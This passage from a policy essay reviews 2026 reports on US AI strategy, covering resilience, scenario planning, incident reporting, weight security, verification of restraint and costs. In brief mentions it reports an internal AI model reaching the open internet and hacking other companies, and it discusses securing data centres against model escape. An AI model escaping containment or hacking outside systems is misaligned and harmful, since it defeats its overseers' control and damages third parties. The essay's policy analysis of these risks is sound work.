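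The review questions RAND's claim that the strategy is relatively cheap, because extra sites and new agencies cost money and take engineers away from other work. It also argues that it is contradictory to doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI but expect them to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. But these tasks differ, because a new drone needs factories and test flights that satellites can see, while a general improvement in a company's AI may leave no visible trace. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which are as easy to hide as the AI itself.

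The most serious problem is that riding out a fast intelligence explosion might only postpone defeat. An agency that has to counter a rival's inventions within weeks would need AI nearly as good as the rival's. Rideout therefore works only if the United States stays fairly close to the leader, even though it isn't trying to win the race.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

A country might also gain more from AI than its rivals do by suffering less damage from it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that when a system is complicated and its parts depend closely on each other, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable.

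Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. Jackson cites a 2026 survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. He expects frequent accidents, some costing billions of dollars, that fall short of a national catastrophe but add up.

A country's real gain from AI is what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 40. A second country starts two years later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, both have accumulated 480 units, and from then on the second country is ahead.

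But eight years is a long time, and the example assumes that the first country doesn't learn from its accidents or use its head start to hold the other back. Jackson's argument is therefore convincing when a lead isn't decisive, but much weaker when it is. He applies it mainly to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe.

Jackson counts five races: to develop AGI, spread AI through the economy, supply it to the rest of the world, use it for military power, and avoid a large-scale disaster. He thinks resilience helps in all five, and helps more when accidents spread easily between systems. Companies and local governments can build much of this resilience without waiting for a national AI policy.

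### Eight possible worlds

The regret table combines how powerful AI becomes with how easily rivals can copy it, though the two can vary separately. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates them with three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that stop improving for a long period? Will breakthroughs be hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI? Two possible answers to each give eight worlds.

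The essay suggests different American policies for the four worlds in which superintelligence is possible.

| Copying | China | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Consider a national project, tighten export controls, seek mutual restraint |
| Hard | Not racing | Protect its lead, let safety work keep up, give allies secure access |
| Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks from many sources |
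| Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, compete to supply AI abroad |

A lasting decisive advantage is plausible mainly in the first two rows. If each question had even odds and the answers were independent, the chance of being in one of those rows would be one in four. But the answers affect one another. China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence, so the situation in the second row could quickly become the one in the first.

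If AI's capabilities are limited and uneven, emergency spending on superintelligence is largely wasted. If AI advances are also hard to copy and China is racing, for example, steady investment in research, robotics and manufacturing makes more sense.

Computing power, energy, scientific talent, manufacturing, allies and risk management are useful in most of the eight worlds. The value of other policies varies much more. Chip export controls are very important if American AI is hard to copy because it needs advanced hardware, but nearly useless if China has its own good chips. The framework helps expose assumptions like this one, but it doesn't assign a probability to each world, so a government would still have to estimate the odds before choosing between conflicting policies.

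### Building capacity before making rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI but not impose strict rules yet. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within about ten years, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, but governments will eventually have to, and building competent institutions takes a long time.

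They don't want to leave AI to the market, because companies don't pay the full cost of threats to national security. They also reject strict precautionary rules, since a government that doesn't know what the risks are can't tell what to restrict. Their alternative has six parts:

- reporting requirements for AI companies
- protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing between friendly governments
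- legal definitions that officials can update quickly
- testing of models before release
- security standards for model weights.

Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of these preparations. Two useful measures may need the same few engineers, and a new government power can do harm as well as good. Winter and Bullock therefore go too far when they conclude that nearly anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth paying for.

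*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, turns similar ideas into a programme for the US government. They want the government to notice new dangers, change policy quickly and contain incidents. They argue against waiting for proof of a danger, because protections take time to develop. A disaster could also turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

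AI companies currently share much of their safety information voluntarily. One recommendation is that the White House science office prepare a plan to make sharing and testing compulsory, which would keep that option open in case the voluntary system fails.

### Early warning

Governments can learn of a dangerous AI from companies' reports, their own tests or spying. The most concrete list of measures is *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

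The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. California and New York have passed AI safety laws, but according to Fist and colleagues, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, had not become law when they wrote, over a year later.

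Executive Order 14409 created a classified process for testing AI models and a way to select "trusted partners". FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that there are no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that the government publish criteria and have independent, federally funded research centres assess the testing standards.

The tests also have to measure the capabilities that bear on strategic risk. The experts on the FAS panel thought benchmark scores were a poor guide to that risk. They would rather know whether an AI can automate much of research, work alone for long periods or affect the outcome of a war.

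To track foreign projects, Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to bring their specialists in Chinese technology together in a single organisation. The agencies would also use satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to find large data centres. This would help them estimate how much computing power a rival has, but they would learn much less about what the rival is doing with it.

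### Time

Protecting a model's weights gains time by preventing a rival from closing the gap through theft. Fist and colleagues cite RAND estimates that a data centre meeting one of the two highest security levels would cost $37–50 million for a small demonstration version and $277–345 million for a larger one. The government could use such a data centre to hold a dangerous model in an emergency, or to test new models with less risk of escape.

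Resilient infrastructure gives people more time to respond by reducing the damage a new model can do. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have widely deployable models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare.

Most of the recommended preparations take far longer than four months. A proposed national effort to find and fix flaws in widely used software would last three years. Another proposal would use AI to rewrite important software in a safer programming language before 2030. New power lines, which the country needs for its data centres, take about ten years on average to plan, approve and build. A government that waits for a clear warning will therefore have few of these preparations in place when it needs them.

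### Credible restraint

A promise to limit AI is easier to believe if others can check it. Fist and colleagues describe several ways to verify what a data centre is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. Chips could report what code they are running, or power meters could distinguish training from ordinary use. A trusted AI could inspect secret records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

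Inspectors could also repeat a small random sample of a data centre's calculations and compare the results. If they repeat 1 percent of all the work, and a forbidden training run consists of 500 pieces, they have about a 99 percent chance of checking at least one of those pieces. This works only in data centres that inspectors know about, so a country would still need spies to look for secret ones.

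None of these methods is ready for use. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them worldwide. A cluster of advanced chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Fist and colleagues suggest letting teams run such clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for catching cheats.

Project Vela is a good precedent for starting verification research before a treaty exists. The United States began the project, which studied how to detect nuclear tests, in 1959, four years before it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

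Secure nuclear forces also make restraint credible. A country that is sure it could retaliate can let a rival's AI project continue, because the project is less likely to end in its own conquest. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even AGI couldn't guarantee a successful disarming strike against a rival that prepares well.

Some of those preparations, such as decoys and changes of routine, can be ready fairly soon, but a new missile submarine takes years to build. American restraint also depends on China's confidence in its own forces. New American weapons that threatened China's submarines would undermine that confidence, even if the United States promised never to use them.

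### The capacity to act

Warnings are of little use to a government if nobody in it can understand them. Fist and colleagues recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year (about eight times the $10 million budget mentioned earlier) and 184 staff. They also want CAISI to have direct access to a senior official and to place some of its staff inside AI companies.

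Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises with companies as well as officials, and a formal review after each incident. The exercises can be short, since one of RAND's games takes only two hours. Egan and colleagues also want a permanent working group on AI and national security to write contingency plans before a crisis begins.

The legal groundwork includes deciding what a government would ask companies to do. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and to plan how companies could move researchers and chips from risky work to safety and defence without going out of business.

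The table gives the available cost estimates.

| Preparation | Estimated cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded CAISI | At least $84 million a year | Budget of about $10 million |
| Early detection of new pathogens | $80 million a year | Would extend existing monitoring of travellers and wastewater |
| Highly secure data centre | $37–50 million for a pilot, $277–345 million for a larger version | RAND has written security guidelines |
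| Hardware for testing verification | Tens of millions of dollars | No mature technology |

Even with the larger data centre, all four would cost roughly $600 million in the first year. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, over 500 times as much. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding qualified people and getting Congress to act.

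### Whether any preparation is free of regret

Fist and colleagues call their measures "low-regret", which is more accurate than "no-regret". They look for measures that target only seriously harmful activities, don't slow the spread of existing AI, and are cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research. The measures also shouldn't penalise cautious developers or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

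Better disease detection and safer software meet these conditions well, because pandemics and hackers are dangerous even without superintelligence. Expert staff and verification research meet them nearly as well. If AI progress stalled, the United States would have wasted some money and talented people's time, but would not have made war more likely.

Hardening data centres is more doubtful because of the security dilemma described earlier. If the United States starts moving its data centres underground, Chinese leaders may conclude they have to act before construction finishes. *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes a similar objection to Rideout, warning that China could see hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance.

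Once heavy physical protection is complete, an attack is less likely to succeed and so less tempting. The danger is greatest during construction, which may take years. Security against theft is less provocative because rivals can still sabotage the project, for example by cutting a power cable, but it does take away their most peaceful way to catch up. A government could reasonably improve security against theft now and leave heavy physical protection until it has discussed the plan with its rivals.

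Measures that extend the American lead over China are the hardest to defend as no-regret. Fist and colleagues put that lead at about eight months and think it could grow to more than two years. For that to happen, the United States would have to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment more tightly, prevent theft and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones. A longer lead could give the United States more time for safety work and more influence in negotiations. It could also convince China that it was about to fall permanently behind, which is the fear most likely to cause a preventive attack. Whether these measures are worthwhile therefore depends on which forecast is right.

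*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will benefit from advanced AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and relations between rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible. By this broader standard, a measure that improves American safety but makes war more likely should not count as no-regret.

A government can also use keeping options open as an excuse for delay, funding research and exercises every year without ever making a difficult decision. The hedge in the regret table works only if the government switches when a lead starts to look decisive. If it fails to switch half the time, and does no better those times than with resilience alone, the hedge's average regret in the decisive case rises from 20 to 30. At even odds, the hedge is then no better than resilience alone.

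Setting thresholds in advance would make delay harder to excuse, but only if crossing one has a definite consequence. In the plan by Fist and colleagues, crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider moving resources away from dangerous research, so officials who didn't want to act could keep putting off a decision. A stronger rule would give them a deadline to either act or explain to Congress why they had not.
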